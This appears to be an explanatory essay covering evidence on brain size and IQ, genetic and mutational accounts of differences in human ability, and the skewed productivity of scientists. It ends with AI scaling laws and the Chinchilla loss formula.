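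Witelson and her colleagues found that Einstein's parietal lobes, which help with spatial reasoning and mathematics, had an exceptional shape. Each half of his brain was 15% wider than average in that region. Two grooves that are separate in most people also seemed to join, and the fold normally between them seemed to be missing. The researchers suggested that he might therefore have had an unusually large, undivided area for spatial and mathematical thought.

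Falk, Lepore and Noe (2013), in *The cerebral cortex of Albert Einstein*, studied 14 newly found photographs of the brain and concluded that the grooves do not join and the fold is not missing. They reported other unusual features, such as four long folds in the right frontal lobe, where most people have three. The area that controls the left hand was also enlarged, as it is in other right-handed violinists, so Einstein's violin practice may have caused the enlargement.

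The best-known claim about Einstein's brain cells comes from Marian Diamond and colleagues, who in 1985 reported an unusually high number of glial cells per neuron. They compared four areas of his brain with the same areas in eleven other men, according to *The Mind of a Genius* (Ramakrishna, 2004). The psychologist Terence Hines reviewed this and later studies in *Neuromythology of Einstein's Brain* (2014) and found no support for the idea that the brain's structure reflects Einstein's abilities. In a passage quoted in *The Myth of Einstein's Brain?* (Neuroskeptic, 2014), he points out that Diamond's team made 28 comparisons, using seven measures in each of the four areas, and found only one statistically significant difference. At the usual 5% threshold, 28 independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance 76% of the time.

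The whole-brain measurements have a similar problem. Witelson and colleagues listed 45, of which about two should fall more than 2 SD from the average by chance. They marked ten as unusual, but nearly all of these describe either the extra width or the disputed grooves.

Researchers also knew the brain was Einstein's, so they could look for a link between any unusual feature and the way he thought. Falk and colleagues noted that Einstein described his thoughts as partly "muscular", and that the areas for moving and feeling his face and tongue were enlarged. Hines doubts that anyone would have predicted from that description that those areas would be enlarged. He proposes asking experts to tell unlabeled slides of Einstein's brain from slides of average brains. Lepore himself told Discover, in *Probing Einstein's Brain for Clues to His Genius*, that there was no way to prove a connection between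 the parietal lobes and Einstein's physics.

Einstein's brain shows that exceptional ability does not require a heavy brain. Anatole France won the Nobel Prize in Literature with a brain that weighed 1,017 grams, about half as much as the novelist Ivan Turgenev's, which weighed 2,012. A few cases can't show whether size helps on average, so researchers need to study many people.

### How closely does brain size go with IQ?

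Researchers can measure living people's brains with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and give the same people IQ tests. The largest analysis of the results is *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022). The table compares its estimate with earlier ones and with one from UK Biobank, a large British health study, reported in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*. The estimates are correlations between brain size and test scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

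| Estimate | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Early MRI study, men only (1991) | 20 | 0.51 |
| First meta-analysis (2005) | 1,530 | 0.33 |
| Larger meta-analysis (2015) | 6,778 | 0.24 |
| Reanalysis of healthy adults only | 1,758 | 0.31 |
| UK Biobank, ages 44 to 81 | 18,426 | 0.28 |
| Pietschnig and colleagues | 26,764 | 0.24 |

Early studies were small, and researchers were more likely to publish strong results. Studies with better IQ tests find higher correlations between brain size and IQ, up to about 0.4. Pietschnig and colleagues tried 432 reasonable ways of choosing and combining the data, which produced correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. Three quarters were no higher than 0.26.

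Brain volume and IQ have a correlation of 0.24, so a person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average scores 3.6 IQ points higher on average. Size accounts for about 6% of the variance in IQ (the square of the correlation). It is a poor predictor of a person's IQ, because among people with exactly the same brain volume, IQ would still have a standard deviation of 14.6 points, compared with 15 in the whole population.

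The correlation might not mean that larger brains make people more intelligent. Children from richer families, for example, might have both better nutrition and better schools. Siblings largely share such advantages, so Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, checked whether the sibling with the larger brain tends to score higher. In a sample of 1,022 people, differences between siblings in brain volume had a correlation of 0.18 with differences in test scores. In another 2,698 people, for whom they had only head circumference, the correlation was 0.19. Two earlier studies had found no such relationship, but each had only about 35 pairs of siblings, so it would have detected a correlation of 0.18 at most about one time in five.

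Genome-wide association studies, which compare many people's DNA site by site to find variants associated with a trait, provide a further test. If larger brains raise intelligence, every variant that enlarges the brain should also raise IQ at least slightly. The reverse need not hold, because a variant can improve the brain without enlarging it. Lee and Morris (2025) describe results that fit this pattern. All 24 of the variants most clearly linked to brain volume shifted IQ in the same direction as volume, which has about a 1 in 17 million probability of happening by chance. Of the 243 variants most clearly linked to IQ, only 62% shifted brain volume in the same direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

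Lee and Morris conclude that brain size probably affects intelligence. However, they note that the pattern weakens when researchers add variants from larger studies of brain size, and suggest that volume may be a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions. A comparison of the sexes also suggests that volume itself is not what matters. Men have considerably larger brains than women on average, but *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports little or no difference in average intelligence.

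### What if size were the only cause?

Two rough calculations, which do not come from any of these studies, show how little brain size alone can explain. Suppose that 1 SD of brain volume is 12% and is associated with 0.3 SD of IQ. Someone with an IQ of 160 is 4 SD above average, so if size were the only cause, their brain would have to be 4 ÷ 0.3, or 13.3, SD larger than average. Multiplying the volume of a normal brain by 1.12 that many times makes it about 4.5 times as large, or over 6 kilograms, and no one has a brain that large. The same correlation implies that people with an IQ of 160 have brains only about 15% larger than average, so nearly all of their advantage must come from something else.

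The other calculation applies the same slope to brains with fewer neurons. A brain with a third as many neurons is 9.7 steps of 12% below the human average. At 0.3 SD of IQ per step, a person with that brain would be 2.9 SD below average, with an IQ of about 56. People with such scores have an intellectual disability, but most of them can hold a conversation and many learn to read, while chimpanzees can do neither. By this estimate, a person with only as many neurons as a chimpanzee would still be more capable than a chimpanzee.

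Neither result is reliable, because the calculations extrapolate to 10 to 13 SD from the average brain size, while almost everyone in the MRI studies was within 3 SD. Like Christiano's estimate for chimpanzees, they also assume that equal ratios of size bring equal gains. If equal amounts of added tissue bring equal gains instead, the person with an IQ of 160 needs a brain 2.6 times normal size, and the person with a third of the neurons has an IQ of 75. The results are also sensitive to the starting figures. Under the equal-ratio assumption, the 10% and 0.35 used to reconstruct Christiano's estimate give the person with a third of the neurons an IQ of 40. A brain several times normal size would also have the energy and wiring problems that Herculano-Houzel describes.

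Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. The slope predicts an IQ of about 72 for half a brain, but outcomes vary widely. Some of these children grow up with scores near the average, because the remaining half takes over much of what the other half would have done. Others have severe disabilities, often because the disease affected both halves.

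Adults with some inherited forms of microcephaly have brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's. They usually have an intellectual disability, yet many learn to speak. This suggests that a human brain has important advantages over a chimpanzee brain of similar size. It doesn't show how much size matters, because the mutations that cause the condition may also harm the brain in other ways.

### Large differences without more neurons

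Millidge's first explanation is that, near the human level, a slight fall in loss might make many more problems solvable. Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text, and it falls slowly as the model grows. Nobody can measure a person's loss, only which problems the person can solve. If a brain with ten times as many neurons could solve ten times as many problems, one with 20% more neurons could solve 20% more. The number of solvable problems would grow exponentially as loss fell, cancelling the logarithmic effect of size on loss, as may also happen with the economic value of AI.

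A steep increase in solvable problems as loss falls would make small differences in brain size matter more, but it can't explain the differences in ability by itself. If size were the main cause, people with larger brains would be consistently more able, but brain volume explains only about 6% of the variation in IQ. The explanation works better if something other than size causes most of the differences in loss, and the steep increase then turns them into larger differences in ability.

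The differences may also look larger than they are, because test makers have little use for questions that everyone or no one can answer. Imagine 1,000 mental tasks, of which everyone can do 900, nobody can do 50, and people differ on the other 50. The most able person can do 950 and the least able 900, a difference of less than 6%. On a test of only the 50 tasks where people differ, the most able person would get full marks and the least able zero. Millidge thinks this is only part of the answer, because the tasks on which people differ include inventing new technology. A small minority of scientists produce a large share of discoveries, so differences that are small by one measure can have large consequences.

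Different architectures could produce almost any difference in ability between brains of the same size. Millidge finds this explanation unlikely because he would expect major differences in design to appear in brain scans and to divide people into distinct types, whereas IQ varies continuously. Test makers impose the bell curve on IQ scores, as the first section explained, but raw scores do not fall into a few separate groups either. Differences in architecture seem a more plausible explanation for savants, who have a rare talent, such as calculating enormous sums in their heads, often alongside a disability.

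Readers of Millidge's post suggested two less drastic possibilities. One was that brains share an architecture but differ in settings, such as how quickly a connection changes strength when two neurons fire together. Engineers choose similar settings when they train a network, and a poor choice can ruin the result. Millidge agreed that this was more plausible than separate architectures. The other was that people differ in what they enjoy thinking about. A child who thinks about numbers for an extra hour a day spends 3,650 more hours on them over ten years. Millidge replied that interests affect particular skills, but that some general ability remains after allowing for them.

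### Thousands of small genetic effects

Many genetic differences could affect settings of this kind. According to Lee and Morris, the variants most strongly linked to IQ tend to act on the development of the nervous system, the specialization of neurons and the activity of synapses. To check whether such variants affect IQ, researchers add up the estimated effects of all the variants a person carries and compare the total with the parents' totals. Chance determines which variants a child inherits from each parent, so the comparison resembles an experiment. In one study, the effect on IQ was about 80% as large after this check as before it.

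Hsu (2014) concludes in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* that the largest part of the genetic variation in intelligence is additive, meaning that a variant raises or lowers a person's score by about the same amount regardless of their other variants. He estimates that finding these variants would take data on about a million people, or roughly a hundred people per variant, which implies about 10,000 variants.

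A simplified model shows how 10,000 small effects can produce large differences. Suppose each variant has a helpful and an unhelpful version, everyone has an even chance of getting either, and all the effects are equal. The average person has 5,000 helpful versions, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone 4 SD above average has 5,200, only 4% more. Their brains could be the same size and look much alike in a scan.

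*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* reports Hsu's calculation that genetic engineering could in principle create people 100 standard deviations above average. The model explains this figure, because someone with all 10,000 helpful versions has 5,000 more than average, which is 100 times the standard deviation of 50. By the same reasoning, genetic engineering could create people almost 9 metres tall, since the standard deviation of height is about 7 centimetres, but their bones could not support them. Effects that add up among ordinary people may not add up that far outside the human range.

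Additive effects among people are not good evidence that intelligence is additive either. Suppose each helpful genetic variant either adds 0.2% of the average person's ability or multiplies ability by 1.002. Someone with 100 more helpful variants than average would be 20% more able in the additive case and 22% more able in the multiplicative case, a difference researchers could hardly detect. With 5,000 more, ability would be 11 times the average in the additive case and about 22,000 times in the multiplicative case. IQ is also based on ranks, so variants that add IQ points could be multiplying some useful output.

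### Harmful mutations and noisy brains

Some of the genetic variation is harmful. Every child has a few new mutations, and a random change to a working gene is more likely to harm it than to improve it. The slightly harmful variants a person carries are called their mutational load. Spain and colleagues (2015) studied the protein-coding DNA of people with very high IQs, and their results fit the idea that rare variants which change how a gene works lower intelligence more often than they raise it. McGue (2015) attributes most low scores not to a single cause but to the combined effect of many genetic and environmental factors, the same ones that produce differences across the whole range of IQ.

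If mutational load explains much of the variation, a normal-sized brain without harmful mutations would be far more capable than any that has existed. Millidge leans towards this explanation, combined with the idea that small improvements make many more problems solvable. He guesses that mutations add noise to the signals between neurons. Noise would do little harm to tasks that the brain completes in one quick pass, such as recognising a cup, but a lot of harm to long chains of reasoning. Lowering the success rate per step from 99% to 95% cuts the chance of completing a 50-step argument from 61% to 8%.

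Noise could also explain why people with higher IQs tend to react faster to simple sights and sounds. A brain can compensate for noise by averaging more signals before it decides, but averaging takes time. If the noise doubles, the brain needs four times as many signals for the same accuracy. However, nobody has shown that mutations affect intelligence this way. The common variants linked to IQ may not be damage, since some may have benefits elsewhere in the body that offset their effect on the brain.

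### Is a better mind just a less damaged one?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) that AI need not pass quickly from the village idiot to Einstein just because their brains share a design. She imagines someone with a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. The owner is building a car and expects that once it can keep up with the slowest rocket car, it will soon match the fastest. But the slowest rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank that could be fixed in an afternoon, while the homemade car might need two centuries of engineering to reach the same top speed.

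People with low ability may likewise have nearly all of the design of Einstein's brain, with some parts working badly, while an AI that performs equally poorly may lack most of that design. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one. AI matched the ability of a dead person long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it would soon match a living person's.

She also argues that people would differ in ability no matter how hard it was to improve on the human brain, because new mutations keep appearing as natural selection removes old ones. If each child had one new harmful mutation and selection removed 1% of the existing ones each generation, the average would settle at 100 mutations per person, with some people having 90 and others 110 by chance. The spread depends on how often mutations appear, how much harm they do and how strongly selection acts against them.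 It would be evidence about engineering only if the harm from a typical mutation were related to the difficulty of designing an equally large improvement.

Alexander usually likes explanations based on mutational load, but he thought this one explained only why people differ, not why the difference between an average person and Einstein should be large compared with the difference between a mouse and an average person. If the human range is as wide as it is on his "Zoological IQ", though, people can have much less ability than an undamaged brain would give them and still be far above chimpanzees.

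Grace's argument does not change the fact that brains with about the same number of neurons differ greatly in what they can do, so a large gain in ability does not always require more hardware. An estimate of the hardware behind an average human mind may therefore be a poor guide to the best that such hardware can support. How easily engineers could find those gains depends partly on why people differ. If the differences come mostly from settings, engineers would have an advantage, because they routinely adjust the settings of AI systems and can test many versions. If the differences come mostly from damage, developers can learn little from them about how to improve a system that never had the human design. AI systems have faults of their own, however. A mistake in the training code can make a network perform much worse than its size would suggest, and correcting it may bring a large improvement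 without adding parameters.

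## Why do a few scientists produce so much of science?

IQ scores don't measure how much more one person can do than another, but we can count the papers and patents a scientist produces. *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (Shockley, 1957) found that some researchers publish at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ much less in how fast they run a mile or speak. The gap in output might reflect an equally large gap in ability. It might also come from small advantages that multiply, or from success bringing money and attention that make further success easier.

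### Lotka's law and Price's law

In 1926, the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of individual chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers fell roughly as 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten. If this law held exactly, 61% of authors would publish just once.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price later proposed that if a field has N authors, √N of them write half its papers. In a field of 10,000 authors, 100 would write half the papers. This follows from Lotka's law only if some authors are implausibly productive, with the most prolific writing around 6,000 papers. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, the top 100 authors write only about 19% of the total.

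Citations are usually more concentrated than papers, but still less concentrated than Price's law predicts. Nielsen and Andersen (2021), in *Global citation inequality is on the rise*, analysed 4 million authors worldwide. Price's law would give half of all citations to the top 2,000, the square root of 4 million, yet the 40,000 most-cited authors held only 21% in 2015. Price had single fields in mind, where a few people can dominate more easily, but the shortfall is large.

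The top 1% held 14% of citations in 2000. Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite* suggests that larger teams may partly explain the rise, though nobody has established the link. If 100 people write a paper and each gets full credit for its 1,000 citations, their combined count rises by 100,000.

Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, found that the most-cited 10% of scientists at universities such as Princeton and Cambridge hold about 65% of the citations, while the least-cited half hold 3%. Citations are also unequal among one scientist's papers. Einstein's five most-cited papers, out of 498, account for 40% of his citations, and the less-cited half account for 1.5%. Across 15 Nobel laureates, citations are as unequal among one person's papers as they are among the scientists at Princeton. Einstein was presumably about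 as able when he wrote his obscure papers as when he wrote his famous ones, so large differences in results can arise without differences in ability.

### Shockley's eight hurdles

Shockley thought that publishing a paper requires success at several different things. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* lists the eight he named:

1. thinking of a good problem
2. being able to work on it
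3. recognising a worthwhile result
4. deciding when to stop and write up
5. writing adequately
6. learning from criticism
7. submitting the paper to a journal
8. persisting with any changes the journal wants

If each of the eight factors is a hurdle that a researcher clears with some probability, the rate of publication is proportional to the product of the eight probabilities. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at every step then publishes 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. If output depended on the sum of the factors instead, that person would publish only 1.5 times as much. Multiplying the factors also means that a brilliant researcher who almost never submits anything will publish almost nothing, because one probability near zero brings the whole product near zero.

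To model a whole population, suppose that on each of the eight factors, half of all scientists score 1.5 and the other half score two thirds, independently of their other scores. The table gives some of the results for 256 scientists.

| Factors on which a scientist scores high | Scientists | Output as a product | Output as an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 25.6 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 28 | 5.1 | 1.29 |
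| 4 | 70 | 1.0 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 28 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.67 |

The best scientist produces more than 650 times as much as the worst if the factors multiply, but only 2.25 times as much if they add. The 37 people who score high on at least six factors, 14% of the population, produce 53% of the output if the factors multiply and 18% if they add.

The product of many factors follows a log-normal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This happens because logarithms turn products into sums. Each standard deviation along the bell curve multiplies output by the same number. If that number is 2.7, someone three standard deviations above the middle produces about 20 times as much as a typical person.

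Shockley concluded that a manager who wants the most research for the money should hire the best researchers, because the best one in a laboratory might earn 50 to 100% more than the average one but produce ten times as much. This assumes that the best researchers are themselves responsible for their output and would produce as much in a new laboratory, which need not be true if their output depends on their colleagues or reputation.

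The publication data fit a model of multiplied factors, but they do not confirm that there are eight. Zener (1968) matched all of Shockley's examples with only three factors, each with an upper limit. A limit makes sense if the factors are probabilities, because someone who already clears a hurdle 80% of the time cannot become 50% better at it. Zener (1970) later reported that the same formula fits Lotka's data and the publication rates of 1,539 clinical chemists. The chemists' data fit neither a log-normal distribution nor a power law like Lotka's. It is statistically hard to tell which of these distributions a set of data follows, as 80,000 Hours notes in *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), so the shape of the distribution is weak evidence about what produced it.

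### Genius as a rare combination

The behaviour geneticist David Lykken applied similar reasoning to inheritance. He proposed that some traits, which he called "emergenic", depend on a whole combination of genes and largely disappear if any one of them is missing. Suppose a talent requires eight rare gene variants, each carried by only one parent, in a single copy. An identical twin of a talented person would have all eight. An ordinary sibling would have a 1 in 2 chance of inheriting each one, and so a 1 in 256 chance of inheriting all eight. The talent would be entirely genetic but would hardly run in families. This might explain why the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss came from a family with no other known mathematicians.

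The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton turned this idea into a formula in which talent in a field is the product of several components, each raised to a power that reflects its importance there. Being 50% better at a component multiplies talent by 2.25 if its power is 2, but by only 1.22 if its power is one half. Simonton added that the components develop at different ages, so a child can seem ordinary until the last one matures, and a prodigy can fall behind as other children catch up.

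These proposals are compatible with the finding that genetic effects on IQ mostly add up, because IQ could be one component among several. But the rarity of families with several geniuses is only weak evidence for them. If a talent were fully heritable and purely additive, the siblings of someone 4 SD above average would average 2 SD above, and only about 1% of them would reach 4 SD. In the multiplicative example, the figure is 0.4%. A few famous families are too small a sample to tell these rates apart. Large twin studies could test the proposals by showing whether identical twins resemble each other far more than twice as closely as fraternal twins do.

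### Success that leads to more success

Recognition tends to go to people who already have it, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the "Matthew effect". Well-known scientists find it easier to get grants, attract good students and find readers. This helps them produce more, which makes them better known. An advantage that grows by 10% a year is almost eleven times as large after 25 years, so two equally able people could end up with very different careers because one had an early success.

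Grants offer a good test, because applicants just above and just below the cut-off should be about equally able. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) cites a 2018 study which found that those just above the cut-off later received more than twice as much funding as those just below it. Differences in talent could hardly explain a gap that large.

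Scientists also compete to be first. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently thought of natural selection, as Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz did with calculus. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had much of the mathematics of special relativity before Einstein published his theory. When two people are close to the same discovery, the one who publishes a month earlier may get nearly all the credit, although science would have lost only a month without that person. A researcher who is slightly faster than every rival could be first many times and seem vastly more productive. Simultaneous discoveries suggest that credit is more unequal than the contributions behind it.

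Citations also depend on topic and country. *Massive covidization of research citations and the citation elite* (Ioannidis, Bendavid and colleagues, 2022) found that 98 of the 100 most-cited papers from 2020 and 2021 related to COVID-19. This reflects the topic's prominence rather than a sudden rise in virologists' intelligence. *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries* (Gomez, Herman and Parigi, 2022) compared the texts of nearly 20 million papers and found that leading countries get more citations than others doing similar research.

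### How much is luck?

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate luck from lasting differences between people. They studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years and measured each paper by its citations after ten years. A scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other, which they call the random-impact rule. Physicists had their greatest success early or in mid-career only because they published most of their papers then.

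Papers published after a scientist's greatest success did no better than earlier ones. This is some evidence against the Matthew effect, although new fame might also have brought citations to papers published only a few years before it.

Pure luck did not fit the data either. If all papers had the same chance of success, physicists would differ only in how many they wrote. In fact, some people's papers consistently did well. Sinatra and colleagues therefore modelled a paper's citations as the product of two numbers:

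citations = Q × p

Here p is the luck of the individual paper, and Q is a personal factor that stays roughly constant over a career. In their fit, the logarithm of p has a variance of 0.93 and the logarithm of Q a variance of 0.21, so luck accounts for about 82% of the variance in log citations for a single paper. A paper 1 SD luckier than usual gets 2.6 times the citations, while a scientist 1 SD above the median in Q gets 1.6 times as many per paper. Luck mostly averages out over a career, so Q accounts for 87% of the variance in a scientist's average log citations over 30 papers.

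Q and the number of papers scale multiplicatively, so writing more papers helps a scientist with a high Q more. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect about 30 citations for the best one, and doubling the number of papers adds seven. With a Q of 10, the best of 100 papers gets about 250 citations, and doubling the number adds more than 50.

Sinatra and colleagues point out that Q could partly reflect things other than talent, such as a scientist's education, institution, gender or field, and that the mathematics would be the same. Their main sample also leaves out everyone who gave up research early.

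### Can the model work without talent?

In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, Simkin (2021) showed that some scientists can have consistently high impact even if all are equally talented. His model relies on scientists' habit of copying citations from other papers' reference lists. He and a colleague had estimated from the spread of identical misprints in citations that about 80% of citations are copied. Some 400 papers also cited an article that did not exist, because a publisher's template had included it as an example.

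In Simkin's simulation, 1,000 equal scientists each publish 25 papers, and the first citations go to papers at random. Scientists then copy later citations, and the chance of copying one rises with the logarithm of its author's total citations. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. Without the advantage for well-cited authors, this would happen about 0.2% of the time. The simulated careers resembled real ones in many respects.

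The simulation shows that a stable Q does not prove talent, but it does not rule talent out. Simkin's own figures give some reason to think that citations reflect real achievement. Fewer than 1% of mathematicians are on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists, but the list includes 6 of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Abel Prize winners are therefore about 29 times as likely to appear on it as other mathematicians.

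Software careers provide a way to separate lasting differences from temporary ones. Ibrahim and Zaki studied about 14,000 programmers and measured each project by how many other software packages came to depend on it. If a lasting personal factor makes someone's projects successful, projects far apart in their career should be as similar in impact as neighbouring ones. If one success only lifts the next few, the similarity should fade with distance. They fitted the correlation between projects k places apart as

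r(k) = A + B × ρᵏ

where A is the lasting part and the rest fades because ρ is less than 1. The lasting part was about a fifth of the total.

The true share may be higher, because most projects had no measurable impact, which makes a lasting factor harder to detect. The part that fades may reflect skill as well as luck or fame, since a programmer can be very good at one technology and lose the advantage when it goes out of use. Ibrahim and Zaki warn against interpreting the lasting part as ability, because it includes a programmer's visibility and position on the platform.

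Other studies have complicated the random-impact rule without overturning the idea of a personal factor. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) describes how a person's best works cluster in periods that can begin at any point in a career. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) confirms the rule in every sample except university staff around the time they receive tenure. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) found that innovation peaks earlier than a random rule would predict. *Consistency pays off in science* (2022) found that the measures that best identify Nobel laureates give more weight to steady, high-quality work than to a few hits.

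### Mathematically gifted children

Measuring ability before people can become famous helps show that it matters. The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971 by giving 12- and 13-year-olds a mathematics test meant for university applicants. His successors, Camilla Benbow and David Lubinski, followed thousands of the top scorers for decades. Even among children in the top 1%, those in the top quarter of that group were considerably more likely than those in the bottom quarter to earn doctorates in science, publish research and obtain patents.

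If scores follow a bell curve, the typical child in the top quarter of this group is only about 0.65 SD ahead of the typical child in the bottom quarter, or 10 points on the IQ scale. Such a small difference can predict careers decades later, which is strong evidence against the idea that ability stops mattering above some threshold. A high score might help a child get into a better university and start a Matthew effect, but the advantage persisted when researchers compared people with similar degrees.

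However, most of these children did not become eminent scientists, and the differences between the quarters were far smaller than fiftyfold. We would expect this if mathematical ability is one of several factors that multiply.

### Could many ordinary researchers replace one exceptional one?

The philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in 1930 that experimental science owes much of its progress to people of mediocre ability. This view, later called the Ortega hypothesis, holds that great scientists depend on many small findings by others. In 1972, the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested it by examining whose work physicists cited. Even physicists of modest standing mostly cited work by a small elite. The Coles concluded that science could probably progress as fast with far fewer scientists.

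Their test is one-sided, because many contributions don't appear in reference lists. A teacher may train a future laureate, and a careful experiment may keep others from pursuing a mistake. Citation copying also favours the elite. Even if most scientists contribute little, a government would have to know which ones to keep. Sinatra and colleagues found that they could estimate Q to within 10% only after a scientist had published about 20 papers, which is too late to choose who should enter the profession.

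Their fitted formula can be used to estimate roughly how many typical physicists it takes to match an exceptional one. A typical physicist has a Q of about 2.5. An exceptional one with a Q of 10 is 3 SD above the middle, which is about one physicist in 740. If both publish the same number of papers, the exceptional physicist gets four times as many citations, so four typical physicists would match that total.

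About one in 117 papers by the exceptional physicist reaches 250 citations, compared with about one in 14,000 by a typical physicist, so it would take roughly 120 typical physicists to produce such papers as often. If the Einsteins in the earlier comparison had a Q of 10, the 10,000 average scientists would receive more citations in total, but the 1,000 Einsteins would make more major discoveries. The figure of 120 is only a guide, because citations are a rough measure of a discovery's importance and the calculation relies on the formula's far tail. Still, having more scientists clearly makes up for a lower Q better when we count all their work than when we count only the best of it.

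The calculation also assumes that people work separately, but Yudkowsky looks at a case in which they cooperated. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Young chess stars coordinated the team, which played far better than any of its members could have alone. Kasparov still won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky estimates that Kasparov's brain had about 10¹⁴ synapses and the voters' brains combined had about 10¹⁸.

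Yudkowsky acknowledges that most of the voters were too weak at chess to contribute much, and that Kasparov was reading the team's public discussions during the game. Voting is also a crude way to combine people's judgments. The game shows how much ability a group can lose when its members can share ideas only through words, but it doesn't show how a well-organised team would perform.

Yudkowsky thinks science has the same problem. The number of scientists grew enormously during the twentieth century, yet he sees no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He believes an extra decade helps science much more than extra people do. He considers whether this is because important discoveries build on one another, but finds it more plausible that the bureaucracy and working practices of human science are to blame. He expects better algorithms, and so better thinking, to matter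 most, followed by the size and speed of a single mind, and then the number of minds.

Yudkowsky admits that his reading of history is an impression, and he mentions that problems may instead have become harder as scientists solved the easy ones. In that case, the additional researchers helped a great deal by keeping progress from slowing. He also points out that the reasons people have trouble combining their efforts may not apply to machines. Developers can copy a trained AI with everything it has learned, and large teams of AI agents can exchange results much faster than people. Yudkowsky's ranking is more convincing for problems that require one deep idea after another than for those that many workers can divide among themselves.

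### From unequal output back to ability

In the eight-factor model, no scientist scores more than 50% above average on any factor, yet the best scientist produces about 26 times as much as a colleague with the average score of 1 on every factor would. A long tail in output therefore doesn't prove that any single ability has a long tail. It also doesn't show that ability is bell-shaped, because the shape of the distribution depends on the scale we choose for ability.

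The lasting differences between scientists seem real but much smaller than the differences in fame. By Sinatra and colleagues' figures, a physicist 3 SD above the middle in Q gets four times as many citations per paper as a typical one. Someone 3 SD above the middle on Q and number of papers combined gets about 13 times as many citations in an average career. Some of this advantage may come from a good university or an early grant.

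If a mind's output is the product of several factors, a modest improvement in all of them could raise output a great deal. Improving only some of them is less reliable, because the others may become bottlenecks, as *Leaky Pipelines* notes. Suppose a researcher has a 50% chance of clearing each of Shockley's eight hurdles, so that one idea in 256 becomes a paper. An assistant that made seven of them certain would raise output 128-fold. If the eight steps were instead tasks that always succeed and take a month each, an assistant that completed seven of them instantly would raise output only eightfold, because the times add up and the last task would still take a month.

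## What does an AI model gain when its size and training are multiplied?

AI developers can triple the size of a neural network and leave almost everything else about it unchanged, which nobody can do with a chimpanzee's brain. They train versions of one design with different numbers of parameters and different amounts of data, measure how well each performs, and fit a scaling law to the results. They can therefore isolate the effect of size, though the answer depends on what they measure.

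### Prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 14% would have a loss of about 2.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of each input, as long as the other inputs are not holding the model back. Ten times the parameters cut it by about 16%, ten times the data by 20%, and ten times the training computation by 11%. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind replaced these separate rules with a single formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

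L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that scaling can't remove, because even a perfect model could not predict exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is from having too little data. Hoffmann's team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Multiplying the parameters by ten therefore shrinks the second term to 46% of its previous size, and multiplying the data by ten shrinks the third to 52%.

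The table applies the formula to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens.

| Change to Chinchilla | Computation | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 10 times the parameters | 10 | 1.89 | 15.1% |
| 10 times the data | 10 | 1.86 | 15.6% |
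| 10 times both | 100 | 1.81 | 16.3% |
| 100 times both | 10,000 | 1.75 | 17.3% |
| Unlimited amounts of both | – | 1.69 | 18.5% |

The first hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 0.12 and the second by only 0.06. These returns are worse than logarithmic returns, which would bring the same gain each time. Parameters and data also contribute additively, so multiplying the parameters by ten lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model trains on one trillion tokens or a hundred trillion.

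Kaplan's team had advised developers to use most of any extra computation to make models larger. Hoffmann's team found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, worse than Chinchilla's, although Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and took about the same computation to train. Comparing an AI system's parameters with a brain's synapses therefore leaves out much of what determines performance, including the amount of training data.

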